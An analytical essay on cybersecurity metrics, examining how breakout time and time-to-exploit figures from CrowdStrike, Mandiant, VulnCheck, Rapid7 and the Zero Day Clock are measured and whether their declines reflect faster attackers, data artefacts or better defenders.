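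Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said in September 2026 that an AI agent had carried out a complete attack in 12 minutes 42 seconds on a honeypot, a decoy system that Amazon runs to study attackers. One attack on a decoy cannot establish how long agents take against real companies, but it suggests that their attacks still took long enough to measure.

### "Breakout time is over"

CrowdStrike called breakout time its clearest signal in February 2026 but began to abandon it within the year. The highlights it published in August from its threat-hunting review gave no average breakout time. On 1 September its chief executive, George Kurtz, told the company's Fal.Con conference in Las Vegas that he had been wrong to say the 27-second record showed attackers moving at the speed of machines. He now attributed the record to people "with better tools" and said "breakout time is over", according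 to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). He added that next year's report would need another metric. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said there was "no gap left to measure". In November the company was still debating what should replace breakout time.

CrowdStrike's latest published average breakout time, for 2025, was 29 minutes. That is 64 times as long as the fastest on record, and it does not support the claim that the gap has gone. Attacks may have become much faster in 2026, but CrowdStrike has not published a newer average.

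The gap could disappear only if almost every intruder broke out instantly. Suppose AI agents need no time at all, and everyone else still averages 29 minutes. If agents carry out a share a of the intrusions that spread, the average is

29 × (1 − a) minutes

Agents would have to account for 83% of these intrusions to bring the average down to five minutes, and 97% to bring it down to one. Krista Case, an analyst who discussed the keynote, considered it a wake-up call but noted that such attacks were not yet happening at scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026). Agents also still need some time. In one of the 2026 campaigns that CrowdStrike attributed to them, an agent took 17 minutes after changing tactics to get password data out of a hospital network's central login server.

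Kurtz and Sentonas are more convincing as forecasters. If agents come to run most intrusions, defenders will have to plan for breakouts that take seconds, and a yearly average won't help them much. Kurtz also had a product to sell. In the same keynote he introduced SafeMind, a system of AI models meant to help defenders keep up with attacking agents.

AI agents also weaken CrowdStrike's original case for using breakout time. In 2019 the company preferred it to counts of zero-days because attackers could buy zero-days but not skilled operators. A group can get some of that skill by renting an AI agent. A fast breakout would then be evidence that the group has access to a good agent, but much weaker evidence that its members are skilled.

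### An indicator near its floor

As breakout time approaches zero, the same percentage drop removes less time. Halving a 29-minute average removes 14.5 minutes, but halving a one-minute average removes only 30 seconds, which may be less than the uncertainty about when the intruder first got in.

When most breakout times are already very short, rare slow cases can also dominate the average. If 99 intrusions take 30 seconds each to spread and one takes ten hours, the average is about 6.5 minutes. If the 99 become twice as fast, the average falls only to about 6.2 minutes. A change in the number of slow intrusions would move it much more. A median would avoid this problem, but it would fall from 30 seconds to 15, which makes no practical difference to a team that needs an hour to respond.

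## Time to exploit: how soon disclosed flaws are attacked

Time to exploit, unlike breakout time, can be negative, because attackers sometimes use a flaw before anyone has disclosed or patched it. Mandiant's average for 2025 was about minus seven days. Other recent figures for time to exploit include medians of 0, 5, 80 and 242 days. What each publisher counts explains most of that spread and much of the decline in the Zero Day Clock, a widely quoted series.

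### Where each clock starts and stops

Mandiant measures time to exploit from when the patch is released. Most other publishers measure it from when the CVE record is published, because patch dates are hard to find. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them but evidence of a patch for only 15.7%.

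Some analysts measure from the date a flaw appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government builds on CVE records. That date may be even later than the CVE record's. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* puts the average wait for an NVD entry at 15 days. If attackers first use a flaw ten days after disclosure and the NVD entry follows on day 15, the recorded time to exploit is minus five days.

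Publishers also measure to different end points. Qualys' *Appendix* defines a "window of weaponization" that ends when an exploit first becomes available, whether or not anyone uses it in an attack. Tenable found public proof-of-concept code for 2.6% of the 63,862 CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025. In 56% of those cases, the code appeared in less than seven days.

Code published as an exploit often isn't one, and even a real exploit doesn't show that an attack has happened. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers review public exploit code. Fake AI-written proofs of concept are now common for prominent flaws, and the researchers most often reject repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub because they contain no exploit code. If time to exploit is measured up to the first repository that claims to contain an exploit, it will shrink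 as the fakes multiply, even if no attacker uses AI.

Mandiant and VulnCheck look for evidence of the first attack. Analysts without that evidence often use the date CISA or a company added the flaw to a KEV catalogue, which can be years after the first attack. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 2,401 come from catalogue listings and only 875 from first-hand observations, such as a honeypot's first detection.

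Recording errors can also shift the dates. In a first version of the same data, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. In one catalogue, 11% of the listing dates had been filled in with the time the flaw's record was published, which makes a flaw with no known attack date look as if attackers used it on the day of publication.

Finally, publishers assign flaws to years in different ways. The Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks time to exploit, groups flaws by the year in their CVE identifier, according to its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*. VulnCheck groups them by the year in which evidence of exploitation first appeared. A flaw with a 2019 identifier that attackers first used in 2025 counts towards 2019 on the Clock and 2025 at VulnCheck. The Clock takes many of its dates from VulnCheck's catalogue, yet its median time to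 exploit for 2025 is 0 days and VulnCheck's is 120.

Two other sources measure the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) covers severe flaws published in a single year, while Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (2026) covers 1,732 flaws in the catalogue, whatever their age.

| Publisher | Start | Stop | Latest figure |
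|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Average of −7 days for 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock, May 2026 | NVD publication | KEV listing or other exploit date | Median of 0 days for flaws numbered 2025 |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median of 5 days for severe flaws published in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days for flaws first known to be exploited in early 2026 |
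| Heaton | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median of 242 days for flaws of all ages |

A single median also does not show how widely the times vary. In Heaton's count, 13.3% of flaws reached the catalogue on or before the day of publication and 45% took more than a year. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report separate medians for flaws exploited before disclosure (4.3 days before) and after it (298 days after).

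### How Mandiant's average became negative

Mandiant's average time to exploit was 63 days for 2018–2019, 32 days for 2021–2022 and 5 days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites an average of minus seven days for 2025.

The average includes zero-days, each of which counts as a negative number of days. For 2023, Mandiant analysed 138 flaws that were disclosed that year and exploited in real attacks. Attackers had used 97 of them (70%) as zero-days and 41 as n-days. If z is the share of zero-days, a the average number of days by which their exploitation precedes the patch, and b the average delay for n-days after the patch, then

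average = (1 − z) × b − z × a

A rising share of zero-days can turn this average negative even if no attacker works faster. If attackers always exploit zero-days 80 days before the patch and n-days 200 days after it, the average is 200 − 280z days, where z is the share of zero-days. The average is negative once z exceeds about 71%.

| Share of zero-days | Average in the example | Mandiant's average |
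|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 days | 63 days (2018–2019) |
| 60% | 32 days | 32 days (2021–2022) |
| 70% | 4 days | 5 days (2023) |
| 74% | −7 days | −7 days (2025) |

Only the 70% for 2023 comes from Mandiant. The other shares and both delays are invented, so the close match shows only that a change in the mix could have produced the series. But matthewnichols writes that zero-days were already the majority in Mandiant's earlier analyses and that their lead grew in 2023, which fits the pattern. Help Net Security attributes the drop to five days partly to this growth and partly to faster exploitation of n-days.

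The share of zero-days can rise because attackers use more of them or because analysts record fewer n-days. The number of zero-days hasn't risen steadily. Google counted 97 in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022 but fewer than the 106 in 2021 (Stone and Sadowski, 2024, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*). Google's count for mobile devices fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025.

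In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, evidence of exploitation came before evidence of a patch for only 59 of 366 flaws (16%), whereas 70% of the flaws in Mandiant's sample were zero-days. The 366 are the flaws for which they could establish the order of the two dates, after setting aside dates on which a catalogue had added many flaws at once. Most of their exploitation dates are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, so they record many zero-days as n-days. Mandiant looks for the first attack, but it also has to estimate some dates because victims and vendors often give only a month or a quarter.

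Patches can still arrive in time when the average time to exploit is negative. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of already-disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. For the other 44%, defenders had more than a month to install the patch.

Patching also matters after a zero-day attack, because the first victims are often few. In a 2012 study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold. Exploitation before disclosure is not new, and an average time to exploit based on the first attack leaves out the later surge.

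### Two VulnCheck figures that disagree

VulnCheck's data for early 2026 seem to conflict on whether exploitation is getting faster. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day of CVE publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). It then fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Over the same half-year, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

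The detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) explain how both can happen.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share of flaws exploited within about a month hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026 (the first two rows combined). The median fell because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total. Attackers may have lost interest in old flaws, but they also had more new ones to exploit, since the number of published CVEs grew by 45% in six months.

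The organisations that supply the evidence also changed, and this affects which attacks get noticed. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that runs honeypots, was most often the first to report exploitation in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress plugins, was most often first, and website software accounted for a third of all the flaws.

The drop from 28.96% to 23.43% is also hard to interpret. If the flaws were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, but attackers can use several flaws in a single campaign. VulnCheck warns that not every flaw exploited on the day of publication is a zero-day. It also published the CVE records for 81 of the 2025 flaws itself. If researchers publish a flaw's CVE record only after seeing attackers use it, the flaw counts as exploited before publication, even if it was already public.

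VulnCheck judged time to exploit in 2025 to be "highly consistent" with 2024, but Rapid7 concluded that it had fallen. Rapid7 found that among flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10 that CISA later listed, the median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days for flaws published in 2024 to 5.0 days for those published in 2025. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5.

Rapid7's published definition doesn't set an equal follow-up period for the two years. Without one, the 2024 flaws had an extra year in which to be listed late, and late listings raise the mean most. Rapid7 counts 146 exploited flaws among those published in 2025, compared with 71 for 2024 and 7 for 2022. The Zero Day Clock has 450 exploited flaws with 2022 identifiers. Rapid7's severity limit can't explain a gap that large, so most of the twentyfold growth since 2022 probably reflects better coverage in Rapid7's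 data.

### The Zero Day Clock

Sergej Epp, head of security at the software company Sysdig, launched the Zero Day Clock to show how quickly defenders were losing time. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* describes it as a live dashboard built on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits. Well-known security figures, including Bruce Schneier, signed the clock's call to action. The following table comes from an audit of the data on 11 May 2026.

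| Year in CVE identifier | Median, days | Exploited by the day of publication | Trimmed mean, days | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 19% | 830 | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 22% | 613 | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 23% | 487 | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 31% | 304 | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 34% | 263 | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 42% | 127 | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 48% | 53 | 620 |
| 2025 | 0 | 54% | 21 | 483 |
| 2026 | 0 | 68% | 2.4 | 44 |

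For each flaw in CISA's or VulnCheck's KEV catalogue, the method subtracts the NVD publication date from the exploit date. It discards flaws exploited more than 180 days before publication, on the grounds that such values usually come from identifiers assigned retroactively. The trimmed mean leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values. The Clock's "zero-day rate" is the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, though some of those exploited on that day already had a patch.

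An earlier version of the method was looser. According to the site's description, the Zero Day Clock then accepted the creation date of a GitHub repository with proof-of-concept code as an exploit date. It also produced a forecast by fitting an exponential curve to the yearly medians:

median = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))

The Clock forecast that time to exploit would reach one minute by 2028. The investment firm a16z, drawing partly on the Clock's data, brought that date forward to 2027, according to Strike's *1 minute*.

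The forecast depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. A least-squares fit to the medians in the table gives a ≈ 794 and b ≈ 0.625, and reaches one minute only around 2040. For 2026 it predicts a median of about five days, where the table has zero. Yet its R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.986, which would pass the site's own test of at least 0.98. The large medians of 2018 to 2020 dominate R², so a high value is weak evidence that the curve is accurate at the scale of minutes and hours. The published forecast must come from other inputs or another fitting method.

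Brian Martin, who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, criticised the data in jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock*. He found that the site defined its measure in two ways, as the time from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation and as the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. He also objected to using CVE dates as disclosure dates, because a CVE record can appear up to ten years after the flaw became public. He suspected that inaccurate dates inflated the Clock's count of zero-days, which was 320 for 2024, compared with 89 in VulnDB.

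Martin's other main objection was that the data from 2018 to 2022 was badly skewed, because hardly anyone kept a catalogue of exploited flaws in 2018. He thought the chart showed "more of a data skew than anything else", but conceded that he couldn't prove it without the raw data. Martin has an interest in the dispute because VulnDB competes with the Clock's sources, but anyone can test his main objections with arithmetic.

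### Recent flaws have had less time to be attacked

The table leaves out flaws that attackers had not yet exploited by May 2026. This right truncation makes recent flaws look as if attackers exploit them faster. A flaw from 2018 with a two-year delay was included, but a flaw published in April 2026 with the same delay would be missing until 2028.

None of the publishers gives the following calculation, which measures the effect when attackers never change. Suppose that, among all flaws that attackers will ever exploit, 25% are zero-days. For the rest, the delay after publication follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.5 years. After T years of follow-up, every zero-day is in the data, but only a fraction 1 − e^(−T/2.5) of the others. The observed share of zero-days is therefore

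0.25 ÷ [0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − e^(−T/2.5))]

After eight years of follow-up, this gives 26%, close to the true value. After 0.86 years, the follow-up in May 2026 for a flaw published in mid-2025, it gives 53%. After 0.18 years, the average follow-up for flaws published in 2026, it gives 83%. The median time to exploit also falls with shorter follow-up, and reaches zero once zero-days make up more than half of the observed flaws. In the next table, each zero-day counts as 0 days.

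| Year of flaw | Follow-up, years | Zero-day share on the Clock | Zero-day share if attackers never change | Median if attackers never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7.9 | 19% | 26% | 341 days |
| 2019 | 6.9 | 22% | 26% | 327 days |
| 2020 | 5.9 | 23% | 27% | 307 days |
| 2021 | 4.9 | 31% | 28% | 277 days |
| 2022 | 3.9 | 34% | 30% | 235 days |
| 2023 | 2.9 | 42% | 33% | 175 days |
| 2024 | 1.9 | 48% | 39% | 92 days |
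| 2025 | 0.86 | 54% | 53% | 0 days |
| 2026 | 0.18 | 68% | 83% | 0 days |

Even if behaviour stays constant, the median thus falls from almost a year to zero. The same assumption gives a zero-day share that matches the actual figure almost exactly for 2025 but is too high for 2026.

The effect doesn't depend on the exponential pattern. In Heaton's real data, CISA had catalogued 13.3% of the 1,732 flaws by the day of publication, and the median time from publication to listing was 242 days. If an analyst had watched each flaw for only one year, 952 would have remained in the sample, with 24% listed by the day of publication and a median between 8 and 30 days. With 30 days of observation, the share would have been 41% and the median no more than a week, even though the flaws and attackers were the same.

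Right truncation doesn't explain the whole table, though. The Clock's median had already fallen to 68 days for flaws from 2021, which had almost five years of follow-up. The calculation still gives a median of 277 days for those flaws.

### Old flaws in new catalogues

Part of the early decline has a different cause, which affects old flaws rather than new ones. CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws, many of which attackers had been using for years. If the listing date is the only one available for one of these flaws, its recorded delay runs to November 2021, even if attackers first used it earlier.

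Suppose that attackers always start using a flaw 31 days after publication, but the recorded exploit date is the day CISA's catalogue opened. The recorded delay is then 1,221 days for a flaw published on 1 July 2018, 856 days for one published on the same date in 2019, 490 for 2020 and 125 for 2021. It shrinks by a year with each later year of publication because the opening day is fixed. The Clock's median fell by 286, 254 and 163 days over the same three intervals.

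This problem is common in open data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 1,041 of their exploitation dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a large batch, and they note that these dates reflect the catalogue's activity rather than the attacks. Late dates also hide zero-days. If attackers used a flaw before its disclosure in 2018 but CISA listed it only in 2021, the flaw appears to have gone unexploited for three years after disclosure.

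For flaws published before 2022 that lack a good KEV date, the Clock can instead use the date on which exploit code entered a VulnCheck database. This shortens some of the inflated delays, but it also means that the Clock measures the time to published exploit code for some older flaws and the time to recorded exploitation for newer ones.

A modest number of late dates would explain the first row of the table. If attackers never changed and 30% of the flaws exploited before November 2021 carried the catalogue's opening date, the 2018 flaws would have a median of about 810 days and a zero-day share of 18%, close to the Clock's 771 days and 19%. The 30% is a guess chosen to fit, and it doesn't explain the results for 2022 and 2023, because those flaws were disclosed after the catalogue opened. The Clock's medians for those two years, 68 and 5.3 days, are still well below the calculated 235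 and 175.

### Can missing cases make an average negative?

By August 2026 the Clock's mean for that year's flaws had dropped to minus 23 hours. Gerlach accepted that missing cases bias the figures for recent years downward, but argued that this bias can only pull a figure towards zero. He wrote that a negative figure requires actual exploitation before disclosure.

His argument holds for a single flaw but not for an average. If attackers used a flaw ten days before disclosure, its time to exploit is minus ten days, and later events can't change that. But suppose two flaws are disclosed on the same day, and attackers use one ten days before that date and the other 300 days after it. The average is 145 days, but an analyst who calculates it 100 days after disclosure has only the first flaw in the data and gets minus ten days.

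The same thing happens with the attackers whose behavior never changes. If they exploit their zero-days an average of ten days before disclosure, the true mean across all flaws is about 682 days after disclosure, but the observed mean after 0.18 years of follow-up is minus 2.7 days. The mean can turn negative only if some flaws are exploited before disclosure, but this need not happen more often than in earlier years.

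Gerlach also argued that most of the distribution must have moved, because the Clock uses a trimmed mean, which protects it from extreme cases. But trimming removes the same number of flaws from each end of the observed data, and it can't correct for the missing flaws, which all belong at the slow end.

### How much of the decline remains

The truncation formula also works in reverse. If s is the observed share of zero-days and F the fraction of other flaws that have had time to appear, then the corrected share is

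s × F ÷ (1 − s + s × F)

With the same exponential delays as before, the Clock's zero-day share rises from 18% for flaws from 2018 to 33% for those from 2023 and 2024, then falls to 25% for 2025 and 13% for 2026. Previously, it climbed from 19% to 68%.

The last two values are probably too low. Real attacks are more concentrated in the first weeks after publication than the exponential pattern allows, so the correction overestimates how many cases are missing among the newest flaws. The 2026 value is also based on only 44 flaws. The values for 2018 to 2020 are probably too low too, because late catalogue dates hide zero-days. A real rise up to 2023 is likely, but smaller than the corrected figures suggest. More than two thirds of the corrected rise is already present in the value for 2022, and most of that year's flaws were published before ChatGPT was released.

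The Zero Day Clock's operators have since rebuilt it with a different method. By September 2026, they compared partial years only with the same period in earlier years, and they measured the share of flaws attacked within 90 days of publication so that old and new flaws had equal follow-up. They also warned that listing dates don't show when exploitation began. At the latest point on the Clock's main growth chart, 134 of 485 newly listed flaws (28%) had entered a catalogue on or before the day of CVE publication. This share is close to VulnCheck's 23% and far below the 68% in the May table, although the May table grouped flaws by identifier and the new chart doesn't.

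VulnCheck provides the most useful test for the period since 2024 because it counts flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. Comparing half-year groups, Garrity gives 196 such flaws for 2024, 194 for 2025 and roughly 200 for the first half of 2026. Tracking every flaw for the same 31 days removes most of the truncation, so these counts are good evidence that early exploitation didn't surge between 2024 and mid-2026.

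The share of published CVEs that were exploited early fell because the number of CVEs grew so quickly. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, and researchers using AI are finding more flaws, many of which attackers may never have wanted to use. The fall therefore isn't evidence that attackers have become weaker.

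## Faster attackers or better defenders

Contrary to premise 2, attackers may not be stronger even if breakout time and time to exploit really have fallen and neither missing data nor a changed mix of cases explains the drop. Attackers may be hurrying because defenders have started catching the slow ones, in which case shorter times are a sign of better defense.

In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), Jason Healey and Tarang Jain interpret the falls in dwell time and time to exploit as signs that defenders are gaining on attackers. Healey is a research scholar at Columbia University who has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House, and Jain was a graduate student at Columbia.

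### The Healey and Jain framework

Healey and Jain consider defenders to be winning if advantages across all of cyberspace shift to them and stay there. They sort published indicators into threat (what attackers do), vulnerability (how weak software and networks are) and consequence (the harm done). For each indicator, they state what we would see if defenders were gaining. They collect little data themselves and look for separate sources that agree on the direction of a trend, because "this project is about public policy, not science".

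| Category | What we would see if defenders were gaining | Evidence in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers have to give up easy methods, such as stolen passwords, for harder ones | A shift to harder methods since 2021 |
| Threat | Defenders find and eject intruders sooner | Dwell time down from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen |
| Threat | Quick patching makes old flaws useless, so attackers need new ones | Time to exploit down from 63 days to 5; zero-days up from 62% to 70% of exploited flaws |
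| Vulnerability | Software has fewer serious flaws | Applications free of the most common serious flaws up from 32% to 52% since 2020 |
| Vulnerability | Owners fix flaws sooner | Median time to fix serious flaws down from 112 days to 37 since 2017 |
| Consequence | Incidents become rarer and cheaper | Mostly worse |

The fall in dwell time is good evidence that defenders have improved. Healey and Jain note that the decline remains after controlling for ransomware and also appears in other companies' data, although it is much smaller in IBM's.

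Their reading of time to exploit is weaker. They suggest that attackers have to use new flaws quickly because companies patch sooner. But Mandiant's average falls automatically when zero-days make up more of the total, and the framework already treats a rise in the zero-day share as progress, so much of the fall from 63 days to 5 may be the same evidence counted twice.

AI could also change which methods are hard. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with stolen credentials, which had been the most common route a year earlier. Under the framework, this shift would count as progress. But *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview turned known flaws into eight distinct exploits within hours, for well under $20,000. If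 exploits become that cheap, attackers may prefer them because they are easy. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before Anthropic announced the model, so this problem mainly affects how to read later editions.

### The same trend, read both ways

Healey's own writings show how uncertain it is whether shorter detection times reflect faster attackers or better defenders. In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, Healey (2021) reported that nearly 70% of breaches took months or more to detect in 2016 and about 25% took days or less, and that by 2020 the proportions had reversed. He thought the rise of ransomware was the likely reason, and cited shorter breakout times in support of this pessimistic reading.

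Three years later, Healey was more optimistic. In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (2024), he called detection time perhaps the best existing indicator and concluded that attackers were losing the contest between hiding and detection, though he added that charts of this kind show only correlation. Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) put the fall in breakout time reported by CrowdStrike, from 84 to 62 minutes, on a backup slide of *Is Defense Winning?*, a slide deck from the same project, without saying which side it favoured. They warned that many of their propositions are ambiguous alone and meaningful only as a group. The 2025 article omits breakout time.

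In a July 2026 essay, Healey interprets faster exploitation as a sign that attackers are pulling ahead, though he does not update the project's table of indicators. He writes that the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack shrank from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. The ten months match the Zero Day Clock's trimmed mean of 304 days for flaws from 2021. If the Clock is his source, the decline is exaggerated because the data do not yet include late attacks on recent flaws. He also compares the time to the first attack on any organisation with the average time to patch, but most organisations are not the first victim.

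Trade press coverage was also pessimistic. SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) describes attackers as exploiting flaws faster than organisations can realistically fix them. Bruce Schneier, who signed the Zero Day Clock's call to action, had earlier called Healey and Jain's work "really good, and important" in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025).

### Did defenders patch faster?

If quick patching forces attackers to hurry, patching should speed up before or while time to exploit falls. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records that allow a partial test. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) tracks the share of known exploited flaws still open on customers' machines 28 days after CISA listed them. Customers patched faster in 2023 than in 2022 and faster still in 2024, when 27% remained open, but the share rose to 35% in 2025.

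Until 2024, the data fit Healey and Jain's explanation. In 2025, however, Mandiant's average time to exploit turned negative even though patching slowed. In Verizon's data, which agree with Qualys's, the median time to fully resolve such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Faster patching therefore cannot explain why attackers would have sped up that year.

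Slower patching doesn't prove that attackers improved, either. Abbasi counts each exploited flaw on each machine as one instance, and the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Defenders were closing more instances than ever, but the number they needed to close had grown sharply. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells automated patching.

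### Harm did not fall

If defenders are forcing attackers to rush, the harm from attacks should eventually fall. In 2024 Healey described how quicker detection had pushed some criminals towards simpler operations instead of encrypting a large company's whole network. If attackers are faster because they have become more capable, they should do at least as much damage as before.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) gives the longest series on consequences, based on public records of incidents and losses.

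| | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant incidents reported per quarter | about 450 | about 3,000 |
| Estimated yearly chance of an incident at a typical organisation | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Median loss per incident | $190,000 | almost $3 million |

Disclosure laws explain some of the growth in reported incidents but not the fifteenfold rise in the median loss, which may partly reflect companies' greater dependence on their computers since 2008. The median dwell time reported by Mandiant fell by 97% between 2011 and 2024, but this large improvement in detection has not been enough to reduce losses.

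Healey and Jain found that one consequence indicator, insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents, was clearly falling. Ransomware revenue fell by 35% in 2024, but the number of victims was at or near a record.

The newer figures conflict. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but 69% of victims did not pay and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of victims who paid rose from 14% to 24% in data from S-RM, a security consultancy. Neither source uses a random sample, and Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) calls the company's own breach data "a sample of convenience".

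Insurance claims suggest that defenders gained ground and then lost some of it. Chubb's *Cyber Claims Report 2026* shows that US claims became much less frequent between 2020 and 2022 for clients of all sizes, which the insurer credits to better security. Since then, claims have generally become more frequent among clients with less than $100 million in revenue and those with at least $1 billion.

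### How defenders can shorten breakout time

Breakout time can fall even if no attacker works faster, because quicker ejection removes mostly slow intruders from the data.

Assume that the time an intruder needs to break out follows an exponential distribution with rate a, so that its mean is 1/a. The time until defenders eject the intruder follows another with rate d, and the two are independent. The probability density of a breakout at time t, with the intruder still in the network, is

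a × e^(−at) × e^(−dt) = a × e^(−(a + d)t)

Adding this up over all times gives the share of intrusions that break out:

share = a ÷ (a + d)

Dividing the density by that share leaves (a + d) × e^(−(a + d)t), the distribution of the breakouts that CrowdStrike can observe. It is also exponential, with the mean

observed average = 1 ÷ (a + d)

Suppose that defenders ejected nobody in time in 2021, so that the eCrime average of 98 minutes was the intruders' true average, and that attackers never changed. The observed average drops to the 29 minutes of 2025 if defenders eject intruders after a mean of 41 minutes:

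1/98 + 1/41 ≈ 1/29

Only about 30% of intrusions then break out (29 ÷ 98), and the rest end on the first machine. Defenders would be doing far better, but the published average breakout time would be the same as if attackers had become more than three times as fast.

The two formulas also provide a test of whether attackers have become faster. Dividing the observed average by the share of intrusions that break out gives 1/a, the average time intruders would need if nobody ejected them. The next table starts from a more realistic case, in which defenders already stop 40% of intrusions before breakout, though that percentage is invented.

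| | Observed average | Share that breaks out | Intruders' own average | Average time to ejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 98 min | 60% | 163 min | 245 min |
| Only defenders get faster | 29 min | 18% | 163 min | 35 min |
| Only attackers get faster | 29 min | 88% | 33 min | 245 min |

The observed average is 29 minutes in both of the last two rows, but the share of intrusions that break out is 18% in one and 88% in the other. For readers to tell these cases apart, CrowdStrike would need to publish the number of intrusions it stopped before breakout alongside the average. Its count of potential intrusions is not enough, because it combines intrusions at various stages.

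The size of the effect depends on how much intruders differ in speed. If every intruder needed exactly 98 minutes, ejection would reduce the number of breakouts but leave the average at 98. Speed may also affect detection. Intruders who rush may set off more alarms, so defenders catch the fast ones first and the average rises. Better-protected networks also raise it, as CrowdStrike suggested for 2018. Better defence can therefore raise or lower the average.

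Ejecting intruders before they break out probably doesn't explain the whole fall in average breakout time from 98 minutes to 29. To explain all of it, defenders would have to eject intruders in an average of 41 minutes. That is within the hour that CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule allows, but the organisations surveyed in 2021 were far slower. Customers whose security software blocks intruders automatically could come much closer to 41 minutes. Unless CrowdStrike publishes the share of intruders who break out, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall ejection explains.

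Selection can also remove whole groups. Healey and Jain warn that pressure from defenders drives weak attackers out of business and leaves "fewer but fiercer predators". If five criminal groups have an average breakout time of 60 minutes, five others average 20 and each group carries out the same number of intrusions, the overall average is 40. When the five slow groups give up, the average falls to 20, even though no remaining group has become faster. Victims then face half as many groups, but the remaining ones are harder to stop.

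### Organisations missing from the averages

A vendor's figures might show defenders winning even while most organisations were losing. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must invest to prevail, relative to a defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that the balance depends on how much both sides invest. When both invest little, more investment helps the attacker, because the defender has probably not found the same flaws. When both invest a lot, more investment helps the defender, who can eventually find and fix nearly every flaw in a system that doesn't change.

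Murphy and Stone object that many defenders never make the investment. They call these trailing-edge organisations, meaning companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching. In a UK government survey they cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

Such companies have often escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by reducing the labour each attack requires. Attackers would then reach more victims, even if each attack took as long as before.

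Cutting time to exploit from five days to zero can make little difference to a company that leaves a flaw open for months, as the credit bureau Equifax did in 2017. That March it learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, and began patching at once, but it missed one old application. Intruders entered through it two months later and stayed for 76 days before Equifax noticed. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had security staff and regular audits, and an earlier audit had found eight deficiencies in its patching.

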